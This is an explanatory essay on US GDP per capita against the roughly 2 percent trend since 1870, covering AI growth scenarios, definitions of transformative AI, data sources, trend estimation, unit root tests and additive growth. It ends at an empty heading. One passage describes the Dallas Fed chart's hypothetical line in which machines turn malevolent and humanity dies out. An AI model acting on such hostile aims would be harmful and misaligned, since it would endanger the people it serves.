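# Long-run GDP per capita under transformative AI, measured against the 2 percent historical trend

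## The 150-year line and the futures drawn from it

GDP per capita is the inflation-adjusted value of a country's yearly output divided by its population. Economists use it as a rough measure of material living standards, especially for comparisons over long periods. In the United States it has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870, steadily enough to serve as the baseline for arguments about the economic effects of artificial intelligence (AI). Some economists expect AI to leave the growth rate roughly where it is. Others, along with many AI researchers, think that sufficiently capable AI could raise the rate to several times its current level or cause a catastrophe.

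*Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time* (Wynne and Derr, June 2025) puts these views on one chart. Wynne and Derr work in the research department of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, but the views in the article are their own, not the bank's. The chart follows US GDP per capita from 1870 to 2024, then splits into four lines that run to 2050.

The trend line continues the historical growth rate, which Wynne and Derr put at approximately 1.9 percent a year. It represents the view that AI is the latest in a series of technologies, after electrification, the internal combustion engine and the computer, that have kept incomes rising at the usual pace, so it should not be read as a forecast without AI. The line just above it shows GDP per capita if AI adds 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade, which would leave it a few thousand dollars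 above the trend in 2050.

The other two lines depict a "technological singularity", a point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and the economy begins to change rapidly and unpredictably. In the benign version, machines learn to produce everything, scarcity ends and the line shoots upward. In the other, the machines turn malevolent, humanity dies out and the line drops to zero, although GDP per capita is strictly undefined when there is no population. Wynne and Derr call both lines hypothetical and see little empirical evidence for giving either much weight. In *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, the political scientist Sean Richey objected that the lines are not based on a model.

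The chart still circulated widely. According to Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures*, Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank built a client note around it and pointed to a future it leaves out, in which AI proves "a damp squib" with negligible productivity gains. The chart shows no outcome between 1.9 percent growth and extinction, but if new technology is what keeps the trend going, a disappointing AI could leave the country below the trend line.

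### Compounding and the ratio scale

The United States produces roughly $30 trillion a year with roughly 345 million people, so its GDP per capita is about $87,000. This average includes company profits and government services, and it can rise while a typical worker's pay does not.

Growth compounds because each year's percentage applies to a base that earlier growth has enlarged. After t years at a yearly rate r, income has multiplied by (1 + r)^t, so small differences in r become large if they last. Over the 154 years from 1870 to 2024, growth of 1.9 percent a year multiplies income about 18 times, and growth of 2.0 percent about 21 times. In Economic Innovation Group's *Understanding AI and productivity*, productivity growth of 2.2 percent a year instead of 1.5 leaves GDP per capita 7 percent higher after a decade. If the faster rate lasts 26 years, the gap is about 20 percent.

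Long-run charts need a ratio scale, also called a logarithmic or log scale, because constant growth looks like a take-off on an ordinary axis, where each centimetre stands for the same number of dollars. At 1.9 percent a year, more than four fifths of the rise since 1870 would fall in the second half of the period. On a ratio scale, each centimetre stands for the same percentage increase, so the step from $10,000 to $20,000 is as tall as the step from $40,000 to $80,000. Constant growth then appears as a straight line whose slope gives the growth rate.

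The ratio scale also shows the difference between level effects and growth effects, which people often confuse. A technology has a level effect if it raises income once and growth then returns to its old rate. The line steepens for a while, then runs parallel to its old path. A technology has a growth effect if the line stays steeper permanently. A boost that lasts ten years, like the one on the Dallas chart, is a level effect. If the line keeps bending upward, the growth rate itself is rising, which is a stronger effect than either.

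Doubling time is the easiest way to get a feel for a growth rate. Under continuous compounding at a rate g, income multiplies by e^(gt), so it doubles in ln 2 / g years, or about 0.693 / g. At 2 percent, that is about 35 years. For a yearly growth rate r, the exact value of g is ln(1 + r). This is close to r when growth is slow, but at 30 percent, using r in place of g gives a doubling time of 2.3 years instead of the correct 2.6. The table uses the exact value, and its last column covers the 26 years from 2024 to 2050.

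| Yearly growth | Doubling time (years) | Income after 26 years, as a multiple of the start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 69.7 | 1.30 |
| 2% | 35.0 | 1.67 |
| 3% | 23.4 | 2.16 |
| 5% | 14.2 | 3.56 |
| 18% | 4.2 | 74 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 917 |

Most of the economic debate is about the scenarios in the first three rows. At 30 percent annual growth, GDP per person of $85,000 would rise to about $78 million by 2050.

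### Scenarios, projections and forecasts

The columnist John Thornhill, in *Who's right about AI*, called the small-boost line the Dallas researchers' "central forecast". They had written only that a boost of this size "might be" a more reasonable scenario than the two extremes. The mistake is easy to make because scenarios and forecasts look the same when drawn as lines.

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, preferably with a probability attached, and events can prove it wrong. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), for example, puts the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. A scenario only works out what would follow if certain things were true. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), Korinek, Jones and colleagues trace modest, substantial and extreme paths for AI up to 2030 and state that these "are not predictions"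 and carry no probabilities. The research organisation RAND uses scenarios to estimate an upper bound on the economic upside. It compares a world where AI only assists people with one where AI can replace them completely, and finds average yearly GDP growth 3.8 percentage points higher in the second.

A projection calculates what follows from stated assumptions, usually that present laws and trends continue. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which does fiscal analysis for the US Congress, makes such projections. CBO's *Demographic Outlook* (2026) projects a 2055 population 2.1 percent smaller than the office projected a year earlier, partly because it lowered its assumptions about fertility. The trend line on the Dallas chart is also a projection, and it assumes an unchanged growth rate. It becomes a forecast only if someone adds that this assumption will probably hold.

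### What counts as transformative AI

Most of the steeper lines come with the phrase "transformative AI", and authors use it in at least three incompatible ways.

The oldest definition of transformative AI compares it to earlier historical transitions. Holden Karnofsky (2016), writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. His colleague Luke Muehlhauser later complained, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, that most readers imagine something far too small. Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and the change after the Industrial Revolution was far larger than those around the Black Death and the two world wars.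 The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) keeps the comparison but adds speed, describing a change at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution in a vastly shorter time.

*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compared four early definitions of transformative AI and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. Some refer to a change "comparable" to the Industrial Revolution, but it is unclear what would count as comparable. World output multiplied far more between 1940 and 2020 than between 1760 and 1840, so these definitions could be stretched to include ordinary software that already exists.

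Other authors define the term by what the machines can do. In both *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) and *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), it means AI that lets unaided machines perform every economically valuable task better than humans. Karnofsky's second, more detailed definition is also based on capabilities but requires less. AI qualifies, for example, if it can do the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs at about the cost of employing people. For a 2025 conference, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek borrowed the image of a "country of geniuses in a data center" and asked contributors to assume that such a technology exists (*Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*). Definitions like these don't specify how fast the economy would grow, so that has to be investigated separately. *The Economics of p(doom)* argues that output growth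 could rise towards 20 to 30 percent a year, the historical pace at which computing power has accumulated, but this is a disputable conclusion rather than part of the definition.

The third approach defines transformative AI by its effect on growth. Ajeya Cotra, also of Open Philanthropy, took the Industrial Revolution to have raised the growth rate of the world economy about tenfold and based her definition on another tenfold rise. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy gives her threshold as AI that drives world output to grow by roughly 20 to 30 percent a year. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025), as reported by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), sets a much lower threshold. It requires total factor productivity, the part of output not explained by the amount of labour and capital used, to grow at least three to five times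 as fast as its historical average. If that average were 1 percent a year, growth of 3 percent would be enough.

A growth definition has the merit that one can measure it. But it makes the growth scenario true by definition. If transformative AI means AI that produces growth of 20 to 30 percent, then "transformative AI will produce growth of 20 to 30 percent" cannot be false, and all the doubt moves to whether such AI will ever exist. Take an economist who expects machines to master every task by 2045 but thinks that construction, energy and other slow physical processes will hold growth to 5 percent. Under the capability definition this economist expects transformative AI by 2045. Under Cotra's, the same person expects none. (Cotra did add a proviso, that the software counts if it would have this effect when used everywhere it was profitable. So slow adoption does not disqualify it, though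 physical limits still can.)

Cotra put the probability of transformative AI at about 50 percent by 2050 and about 80 percent by 2100. Under that definition of transformative AI, these are also probabilities of extraordinary growth, so any good economic reason to expect growth of about 3 percent until 2100 would be a reason to reject those probabilities. Davidson therefore looked for one.

In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, by 2030 AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work and GDP grows by 15 percent a year. They call these effects transformative, although growth is below Cotra's rate and AI is still well short of doing every task. "Singularity" is ambiguous in the same way. Wynne and Derr apply it to machine intelligence, while the economist William Nordhaus, whom the Stanford lab quotes, defined an "economic singularity" as a boundary after which growth itself rises rapidly.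 The safest usage keeps Karnofsky's rough sense of "transformative", an economic effect at least comparable to the Industrial Revolution's, and leaves the growth rate open.

"Explosive growth" is a narrower term, usually defined as growth in world output of more than 30 percent a year. *Explosive growth from AI automation* also requires output to exceed its previous peak by 30 percent, which rules out rebounds. For example, if a disaster halved world output and it grew 40 percent the next year, the world would still be poorer than before the disaster.

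### From total output to output per person

Davidson, Cotra, RAND and Korinek and colleagues all state their growth rates for total output, of the world or of one country. The Dallas chart shows output per person. The link between them is simple: as Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy's present name, explains in a plain-language companion to Davidson's report, world output equals the number of people times their average income. Growth rates therefore combine as follows:

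1 + growth of total GDP = (1 + growth of GDP per capita) × (1 + population growth)

When the rates are small, subtracting population growth from GDP growth is close enough.

Converting total growth to growth per person matters most for slow-growth projections. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Demographic, Economic, and Conventional Budget Outlook, 2026-2056 (May 2026)* projects that US GDP growth will slow from 2.2 percent to 1.1 percent over thirty years, while population growth falls from 0.47 percent to 0.08 percent. GDP growth per person therefore falls from about 1.7 percent to 1.0 percent, starting slightly below the historical trend of 1.9 percent and ending at about half of it. Comparing the 2.2 percent total with that trend would make the projection appear to start above it.

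When GDP grows very fast, population growth makes little difference to the per-person rate. CBO projects that the US population will grow by an average of 0.3 percent a year over the next decade, so the 15 percent GDP growth in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario would be 14.7 percent per person. Explosive growth of 30 percent, with world population growing by 0.9 percent, would be about 29 percent per person.

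Some results need no conversion to per-person terms. Korinek and colleagues also report how far GDP in 2030 stands above a no-AI path, the course the economy would take if AI added nothing: 1.6 percent in the modest scenario, 8.3 percent in the substantial one and 32 percent in the extreme one. If AI doesn't change the size of the population, the same percentages apply to GDP per person, because both paths are divided by the same number of people. Drawing the result as a line still requires the no-AI path itself.

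Two other conversions take more than arithmetic. The first is from world growth to US growth. World growth includes poorer countries catching up, and US growth in an AI boom would depend heavily on where the data centres and factories were located. The second is from labour productivity, or output per hour worked, to output per person. The two grow at the same rate only while hours worked per person stay constant. That is a fair assumption for a small boost but a poor one for the extreme scenario, in which nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed by 2030.

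Anyone who draws such a chart must therefore choose a data series, a starting year, a growth rate for the path without AI, and the size, date and duration of AI's effect. They must also decide whether "transformative" describes the AI itself or the growth it produces, express every path as output per person, and say which paths they expect.

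## Choosing the data and measuring the trend

To measure US income per person from 1870 to the present, researchers have to join the official accounts, which start in 1929, to estimates that economic historians pieced together from censuses. Those estimates are good enough to support a trend of about 2 percent a year. The exact figure depends on the source, the first year and the last year, and these choices can change it by as much as a modest boost from AI would.

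### The available series

Dividing the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real Gross Domestic Product* by the bureau's *Population* series gives real GDP per person for every year since 1929. In 2017 prices, it rose from $9,773 in 1929 to $68,525 in 2024.

The best-known longer chart comes from Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford. *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (2023) uses the official accounts from 1929 on and, for earlier years, data that Robert Barro and José Ursúa compiled to capture economic fluctuations in 42 countries. On a ratio scale, the combined series stays very close to a straight line with a slope of 2.0 percent a year. An earlier version of the chart, in *The Facts of Economic Growth* (2015), took its pre-1929 data from the economic historian Angus Maddison. Both that version and the latest one, in the slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026),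 have the same 2.0 percent line.

The Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *Maddison Project Database 2023* (2023), maintained by Maddison's successors, is the main source for comparing countries. It covers 169 countries up to 2022.

A third source, the Long Term Productivity project of Antonin Bergeaud, Gilbert Cette and Rémy Lecat, has yearly GDP per capita, labour productivity and total factor productivity for 23 countries. Its series start in 1890, according to Princeton University's catalogue, so it cannot be used to measure a trend from 1870. It is the better choice when AI's effect in a scenario is expressed as a productivity gain. The San Francisco Fed (2026) used it to compare AI with electricity.

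### Joining series and adjusting prices

The usual way to join two series is to keep the level of the more reliable one and borrow only growth rates from the other. With 1929 as the joining year:

income in year t = official income in 1929 × (old series in year t ÷ old series in 1929)

In Jones's 2015 data, income grew by 1.76 percent a year from 1870 to 1929. Working back at that rate from the 1929 figure of $9,773 gives about $3,460 for 1870, in 2017 prices. The calculation uses only the ratio of Jones's 1929 and 1870 values, so their price base cancels out.

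Both series must already exclude inflation. The bureau does this with chained dollars. It measures how much quantities changed between neighbouring years, links the changes into an index, and scales the index to the prices of one base year. In an example from *Historical Statistics of the United States*, the index was 23.23 in 1951 and 24.16 in 1952, and GDP in 1952 was $358.6 billion. GDP in 1951, in 1952 dollars, was therefore 358.6 × 23.23 / 24.16, or $344.8 billion. A different base year would multiply every value by the same factor, so growth rates would not change.

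Comparisons between countries also have to adjust for differences in the cost of living. Maddison's series use international dollars, each of which buys the same amount everywhere. According to the documentation in Our World in Data's *GDP per capita*, the Maddison Project compares price levels in 1990 and 2011, and reconciles the two comparisons by adding a fixed correction to each country's yearly growth between those dates. A country's growth in the database can therefore differ from growth in its own national accounts.

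The choice of source makes a surprisingly large difference, even for the United States. In the Maddison Project's 2020 figures, US income per person rises from $4,803 in 1870 to $55,335 in 2018, in 2011 prices, or 1.67 percent a year. The official accounts, joined to Jones's rate for the earlier years, give 1.96 percent over the same period. About two thirds of the gap arises between 1929 and 1973, probably because of different price weights and different editions of the official figures. The official accounts are the natural choice for a US trend, and Maddison's data for comparing countries. Problems arise when a chart takes its trend from one source and its income levels from the other.

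### How good are the figures before 1929?

All the early estimates use data collected for other purposes. Rhode and Sutch's *Estimates of National Product Before 1929* traces them to Simon Kuznets and two of his students, John Kendrick and Robert Gallman. The three economists took output for 1869, 1879 and so on from the federal censuses of agriculture and manufacturing. For the years between, they had patchier evidence, such as statistics on commodity output, and filled the gaps by interpolation.

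Williamson, in *Sources and Techniques Used in the Construction of Annual GDP, 1790-1928*, describes a similar series in which farm output and the value of housing grow at a constant rate between benchmarks. He advises against using it for "sophisticated time series analysis".

The smoothing is easy to see in Maddison's yearly figures, which the blog post *US Real Per Capita GDP from 1870–2001* (2012) reproduces. Growth stays between 1.40 and 1.80 percent in every year from 1871 to 1888, despite the financial panic of 1873 and the slump after it. Real economies don't grow that evenly, so part of the line's early straightness comes from the smoothing, which matters for any test of how stable the trend has been.

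The average growth rate is more certain, since most of the scholarly dispute has been about the size of booms and slumps. Christina Romer argued that the standard series exaggerates them before the First World War, while Nathan Balke and Robert Gordon built an alternative that swings about as much as the standard one. Revisions to the level of output have had modest effects on growth. Kendrick raised Kuznets's estimates by a fairly stable 3 to 4 percent, and Gallman raised the earliest benchmarks, which lowered estimated growth before 1889. Rhode and Sutch put growth per person at about 1.7 percent a year from 1869 to 1929, close to Jones's 1.76 percent.

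Measuring over a long span also reduces the effect of errors in early income estimates. If true income in 1870 was 10 percent higher than the estimate, true growth from 1870 to 2024 was only 0.06 percentage points a year lower than estimated.

### Two ways to calculate the rate

The simpler method uses only the first and last values:

r = (last value ÷ first value)^(1 / number of years) − 1

From 1929 to 2024, income per person multiplied 7.01 times in 95 years, so r = 7.01^(1/95) − 1, or 2.07 percent.

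The alternative is a regression, which uses every year. It fits a straight line, ln y = a + gt, to the logarithm of income y, choosing a and g to make the sum of the squared gaps between line and data as small as possible. The slope is

g = Σ(t − t̄)(ln y − mean of ln y) / Σ(t − t̄)²

where t̄ is the middle of the period. For 1929 to 2024 the top of the fraction is 1,628.3 and the bottom is 73,720, so g = 0.0221. Converted to a yearly rate with e^g − 1, that is 2.23 percent.

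The two methods disagree because of the Great Depression, when income per person fell by 29 percent between 1929 and 1933. This slump does not affect the endpoint method. In a regression, however, the years near either end have the most leverage, so a slump near the start pulls the left end of the line down and makes it steeper. Freerangestats.info's *Long term economic growth rates* (2026) notes that a constant-growth line between endpoints is "definitely not the same as a line of best fit".

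The table applies both methods to periods ending in 2024. The 1870 and 1900 rows join the official accounts to Jones's growth rates for earlier years. They have no regression because so many of the early yearly values are interpolated. The last two columns project income at the endpoint rate, starting from $85,000 in 2024, in 2024 prices.

| First year | Endpoint rate | Regression rate | Income in 2050 | Income in 2100 |
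| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1870 | 1.96% | – | $141,000 | $371,000 |
| 1900 | 2.01% | – | $143,000 | $387,000 |
| 1929 | 2.07% | 2.23% | $145,000 | $404,000 |
| 1950 | 1.97% | 1.97% | $141,000 | $374,000 |
| 1973 | 1.71% | 1.74% | $132,000 | $309,000 |
| 2007 | 1.24% | 1.43% | $117,000 | $217,000 |

The table's four starting years up to 1950 all give endpoint rates within 0.1 percentage points of 2 percent. The two later starting years give clearly lower rates, and projected income in 2100 is nearly twice as high using the 1929 rate as using the 2007 rate. The 2007 row is weak evidence about the long run because it covers only 17 years and starts at a peak just before a deep recession. The 1973 row is stronger evidence because it covers half a century.

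When projecting from a regression, it is safer to take only the slope from the fitted line and to start from the latest data. The line fitted from 1929 passes through about $79,000 in 2024, in 2017 prices, which is 15 percent above actual income. A scenario that continues this line would therefore start with about seven years of growth that has not happened.

### Why 1.9 and 2.0 are both right

Wynne and Derr give the historical rate as approximately 1.9 percent, and Jones draws it as 2.0 percent. Both figures round a rate of about 1.95 percent. The joined series for 1870 to 2024 gives a continuous rate g of 1.94 percent and a yearly rate r of 1.96 percent, so the same data round to 1.9 or 2.0 depending on the formula.

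The average also depends on the last year of data. Jones's 2015 calculation runs from 1870 to 2007 and gives a continuous rate of 2.03 percent. Slower growth since then has pulled the average down. Adding 2025 leaves both figures the same to two decimals, since the bureau's *Real gross domestic product (chain-type quantity index)* and population series imply growth of about 1.6 percent per person that year.

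GDP per capita of $85,000 in 2024 would grow to about $138,700 in 2050 and $355,000 in 2100 at 1.9 percent a year. At 2.0 percent, it would reach about $142,200 and $383,000, which is 2.6 percent higher in 2050 and 7.7 percent higher in 2100.

Rounding the baseline growth rate up instead of down adds about $3,600 to income in 2050. This difference is small compared with the uncertainty about AI, but large compared with some of AI's proposed effects. The Dallas researchers' small boost, 0.3 percentage points for ten years, adds about $4,100. Anyone comparing a modest AI scenario with the trend therefore needs to use the same baseline rate in both, to at least two decimal places.

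### Errors that tilt the line

Several common mistakes have a predictable direction:

- Joining different price bases usually overstates growth, because older dollars make early incomes look smaller. Maddison's figure for 1870 is $2,445 in 1990 prices. Comparing it directly with $68,525 in 2017 prices gives 2.19 percent a year instead of 1.96.
- Starting in a slump overstates growth, and starting in a boom understates it. Growth to 2024 averages 2.54 percent from 1933, the bottom of the Depression, but 1.67 percent from 1944, the height of war production.
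- Ending in a slump understates growth. From 1950 to 2007 the average is 2.18 percent, and extending the period to 2009 cuts it to 2.04. Jones avoids both problems by measuring from peak to peak.
- Using total GDP in place of GDP per person overstates growth whenever the population is rising. Total US output grew by 3.18 percent a year from 1929 to 2024, over a point faster than output per person.
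- Reading a linear axis as if it were a ratio scale can make even slowing growth look like acceleration. Income per person rose by about $430 a year between 1929 and 1973 and by about $780 a year between 1973 and 2024, in 2017 prices. The percentage rate fell from 2.5 to 1.7.

### What the United States stands for

Economists use the US line to measure how fast income grows at the technological frontier, meaning in the richest countries of the time. A poorer country can grow quickly by adopting machines and methods that already exist elsewhere, which economists call catch-up growth, but a country at the frontier has to wait for someone to invent new ones. Its growth is therefore a better guide to what a new technology such as AI adds.

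Growth in other countries has been much less steady. The rates below use Maddison's older estimates in 1990 international dollars, which end in 2008 and show slightly slower US growth than the official accounts do.

| Yearly growth of GDP per capita | 1870–2008 | 1870–1950 | 1950–2008 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 1.9% | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| United Kingdom | 1.5% | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| Western Europe | 1.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% |
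| Japan | 2.5% | 1.2% | 4.4% |
| China | 1.9% | −0.2% | 4.8% |
| World | 1.6% | 1.1% | 2.2% |

China and the United States have the same average growth rate over the whole period, to one decimal, but only the United States has anything like a steady trend. Chinese income per person fell slightly over the first eighty years, then grew fifteenfold over the next fifty-eight. Newer estimates show higher Chinese incomes in the 1950s and slower growth afterwards, which would reduce the contrast. Japan and Western Europe also grew fastest after 1950, as they rebuilt from war and caught up with the United States. Japan's growth slowed sharply once it was rich.

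World average GDP per capita combines frontier growth with catch-up growth, and since 1950 it has risen slightly faster than US GDP per capita. It is the right baseline for scenarios about world output, including most definitions of explosive growth. Extrapolating its recent growth rate assumes that poorer countries still have plenty of catching up to do, so it would probably overstate growth if most of them had already caught up.

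The US line also has a selection problem. The United States is an obvious choice in hindsight because it became the richest large economy, stayed that way, and fought both world wars without having its industrial heartland destroyed. Argentina was richer than France or Germany in 1913, but by 2018 its income per person was less than half of theirs. Someone choosing a country in 1870 to represent the frontier would probably have picked Britain, which had an income 30 percent above that of the United States in Maddison's estimates and then grew by 1.5 percent a year.

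One way to reduce this bias is to measure growth in the leading economy rather than in one fixed country, starting with British income in 1870 and ending with American income in 2008. On Maddison's figures, this gives growth of 1.7 percent a year, against 1.9 percent for the United States alone. The difference is due to America catching up with Britain. That catch-up may have been smaller than these figures suggest, because the Maddison Project has since revised its comparison of the two countries and now has American income matching British income by 1880.

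## Testing how far the trend can be trusted

US income per person has stayed close to a 2 percent growth line since 1870. This could be because the economy returns to the line after every boom or slump, or because each shock shifts the path permanently and the shocks have roughly cancelled out so far. The two explanations fit past data about equally well, but they imply very different ranges for future income.

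### Shocks that fade and shocks that last

Economists call the first kind of path trend-stationary. If y is the logarithm of income per person and g the trend growth rate, then

y(t) = a + gt + u(t), where u(t) = φu(t−1) + e(t)

Here u is the gap between income and the line, e is the new shock in each year, and φ, a number below 1, is the share of last year's gap that remains. If φ is 0.8, a gap of 10 percent below the line shrinks to about 1 percent after ten years.

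If φ equals 1, the gap never closes, and the path has what economists call a unit root:

y(t) = y(t−1) + g + e(t)

Growth still averages g, but income does not return to a fixed trend line. After a 10 percent fall, the best forecast starts from the new level of income and is 10 percent lower for every later year.

The table shows how much this matters, assuming that income starts on the trend line at $85,000 in 2024, g is 2 percent, and the yearly shocks have a standard deviation (a measure of their typical size) of 3 percent.

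| | 95% range for 2050 | 95% range for 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shocks fade (φ = 0.8) | $129,000–$157,000 | $347,000–$422,000 |
| Shocks last (φ = 1) | $105,000–$192,000 | $229,000–$639,000 |

If shocks fade, the range soon settles at about 10 percent either side of the trend line. If they are permanent, the standard deviation grows to 3√h percent after h years, which is 15 percent by 2050 and 26 percent by 2100.

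Both rows assume that the forecaster knows g exactly. With a unit root, 154 years of such data give average growth only to within about half a percentage point either way, because the standard error is 3/√154, or 0.24 points. Allowing for this uncertainty widens the range for 2100 to about $205,000 to $716,000. The small AI boost on the Dallas chart, worth about $4,100 in 2050, would be too small to detect within any of these ranges.

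### What the long data show

The usual test for a unit root, the Dickey-Fuller test, is a regression of each year's change in y on the previous year's level:

change in y = μ + βt + αy(t−1) + recent changes in y + error

In the simple model above, α is φ − 1. A clearly negative α means that income tends to return to a line, while an α of zero means a unit root. The test starts by assuming a unit root and rejects it only if the evidence is strong. *The Great Wars, the Great Crash, and the Unit Root Hypothesis* (Ben-David and Papell, 1994) applied the test to 16 rich countries, mostly from 1870 to 1989. For income per person, it could reject the unit root only in the United States.

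A bend in the trend can distort this test's result, however. If a country's income grows by 1 percent a year until 1939 and 3 percent afterwards, it never returns to a single straight line, even if it stays close to one line before 1939 and another afterwards. Ben-David and Papell therefore let each country's line jump and change slope once, in the year that made the evidence against a unit root strongest. They then rejected the unit root for 11 of the 16 countries. Most of the breaks came during a world war, but the American break came in 1929.

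After the break, income per person grew on average two and a half times as fast as before. Some of this was recovery from the war or the Depression. To exclude it, Ben-David and Papell extended each country's pre-break trend line and counted growth only after income had caught up with it. In the 14 countries where they could do this, growth still averaged 2.95 percent a year, compared with 1.43 percent along the old trend lines. The United States and Canada were exceptions, returning to roughly their old paths.

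A test that allows only one break puts the postwar boom and the slower growth after it in the same period. Ben-David, Lumsdaine and Papell (2001), in *Unit Roots, Postwar Slowdowns and Long-Run Growth*, allowed two breaks to separate them and rejected the unit root for 12 of the 16 countries. The table gives their average growth rates of income per person.

| | Break years | Before first break | Between breaks | After second break |
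| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 1929, 1955 | 1.77% | 2.13% | 1.85% |
| United Kingdom | 1918, 1945 | 1.12% | 1.13% | 2.13% |
| France | 1939, 1974 | 1.29% | 3.49% | 1.86% |
| Japan | 1944, 1973 | 1.69% | 7.68% | 3.29% |
| Average of 16 countries | – | 1.32% | 3.39% | 2.39% |

The average country grew nearly twice as fast in the last period as in the first, but the United States grew only 5 percent faster. Ben-David and colleagues warn against generalizing about growth from the American case.

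Later work undermined the unit root results but not the finding about growth rates. Kejriwal and Lopez (2010), in *Unit Roots, Level Shifts and Trend Breaks in Per Capita Output*, point out that the earlier tests consider only two possibilities, that income returns to a trend line with a break or that it has a unit root and no break. If income has both a unit root and a break, the tests may reject the unit root only because of the break.

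Kejriwal and Lopez first tested each country for breaks, using methods that work with or without a unit root. They then tested for a unit root, allowing the same breaks under both hypotheses. Using data from 1870 to 2006, they could not reject the unit root for any of 19 rich countries. They also did not find some of the breaks reported earlier. The two-break study had divided Australian history into periods with average growth of 1.31, 0.65 and 1.87 percent, but Kejriwal and Lopez found no break and average growth of 1.4 percent.

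Failing to reject a unit root doesn't prove that there is one. Income that closed 5 percent of its gap with the trend each year would be hard to distinguish from income that never closed it, even with 137 years of data. The interpolated figures for the early decades weaken the tests further. Even so, the narrow ranges in the first row of the earlier table are not reliable.

The studies largely agree on growth rates. Kejriwal and Lopez found clear changes of slope in 13 countries. Where slopes changed, growth in the last period averaged about three times growth in the first. For the United States, they found one jump in the level of income around the Second World War and no change in slope.

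So "150 years of steadiness" fairly describes average growth in the United States, and perhaps in Canada and Australia, but not in most other rich countries. It also describes the growth rate rather than the level of income. The regression line fitted from 1929 lies 15 percent above actual US income in 2024. If shocks last, there is no reason to expect the economy to close that gap, and a one-time gain from AI need not fade either.

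### Growth by constant amounts

All these tests use logarithms, so they assume that income grows by a steady percentage between breaks. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, challenges that assumption for total factor productivity (TFP). If A is the level of TFP, the standard exponential model and Philippon's additive model predict that after τ years it will be

exponential: A(1 + g)^τ

additive: A + bτ

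where b is a constant amount. Setting US TFP to 1 in 1947, Philippon finds that it has since risen by about 0.0245 each year. That was growth of 2.45 percent at first but only about 0.9 percent by 2019, because the same increment was being added to a much higher level. In this model the famous productivity slowdown since the 1970s is what one should expect from steady progress.

Philippon fitted both models to the years 1947 to 1983 and used them to forecast 1984 to 2019. The models fit the first period equally well, but the exponential forecast for the second was far too high. He also found that a quadratic curve fits US GDP per person since 1890 slightly better than an exponential one, which misses the final value by 13 percent. A line that looks straight on a ratio scale is therefore weaker evidence of constant percentage growth than it seems.

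The main test covers 23 countries from 1890 to 2019. For each year, Philippon estimated g and b using only earlier data, giving the newest observation a weight of 5 or 10 percent, then forecast TFP ten years ahead. The table shows the typical forecast error (the root mean square error) as a share of a country's average TFP.

| Period | Weight on newest year | Additive model | Exponential model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
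| 1890–2019 | 5% | 0.130 | 0.171 |
| 1890–2019 | 10% | 0.128 | 0.168 |
| 1950–2019 | 5% | 0.102 | 0.162 |
| 1950–2019 | 10% | 0.103 | 0.145 |

The additive model did better than the exponential model in every country, and the exponential model's errors were roughly 30 to 60 percent larger. The exponential model does worst after a run of good years, when it projects compounding growth that doesn't happen. For the United States, the gap widens with the forecast horizon. At ten years, the errors are 0.107 for the exponential model and 0.086 for the additive model, and at twenty years they are 0.209 and 0.145.

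No single value of b fits all of modern history. A statistical test puts a break in the US series at about 1933, after electricity and the internal combustion engine had spread through the economy. With TFP set to 1 in 1890, the yearly increment rose from 0.017 to 0.057. For earlier centuries, Philippon used British income per person, raised to the power of two thirds, to stand in for TFP. This measure hardly grew before about 1650. It rose by 0.0014 a year from then until about 1830, and then by 0.0058 a year until the First World War. The break around 1650 is the least certain, because people may simply have started working longer hours.

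If Philippon is right, the long US trend is less reassuring, because percentage growth fades within each technological era until an occasional jump in b restores it. The average of about 2 percent since 1870 would then depend heavily on one jump around 1930, and growth would keep fading until the next jump.

### Why income per person still curves upward

Additive TFP growth does not make income per person a straight line on an ordinary axis, because higher productivity also makes it worthwhile to invest in more capital. In Philippon's model,

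output per hour = A × k^α

where k is capital per hour worked and α, the weight on capital, is about 0.3. Firms add capital until the return on the last machine equals its cost, which makes k^(1−α) proportional to A. Substituting this into the equation makes output per hour proportional to A^(1/(1−α)), or roughly A^1.43. When A rises from 1 to 2 to 3, output per hour rises from 1 to 2.7 to 4.8, so the second step is larger than the first. Yearly gains in income keep getting bigger in dollars, while the percentage growth rate falls towards zero.

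If the postwar increment continues and hours worked per person stay constant, US income per person would rise from $85,000 in 2024 to about $113,000 in 2050 and $173,000 in 2100. At 2 percent a year, it would reach $142,000 in 2050 and $383,000 in 2100. By 2100, whether growth adds a constant amount or a constant percentage therefore matters far more than whether the rate is 1.9 or 2.0 percent.

Even the additive path could be too optimistic. Philippon's increments include the effects of more schooling, and of women and Black men entering occupations that had been largely closed to them. If the country can't repeat those gains, b may fall.

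The two models also imply different lasting effects from a temporary burst of innovation. Philippon imagines that the productivity boom of the 1930s had come two decades earlier. Under exponential growth, US output per hour would now be twice as high, because all later progress would have built on a higher base, while under additive growth GDP would be only about 15 percent higher. He finds the doubling implausible. Exponential growth, he argues, requires discoveries to keep leading to further discoveries, which he thinks is almost impossible in the service sector without a true AI revolution.

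### The case against additive growth

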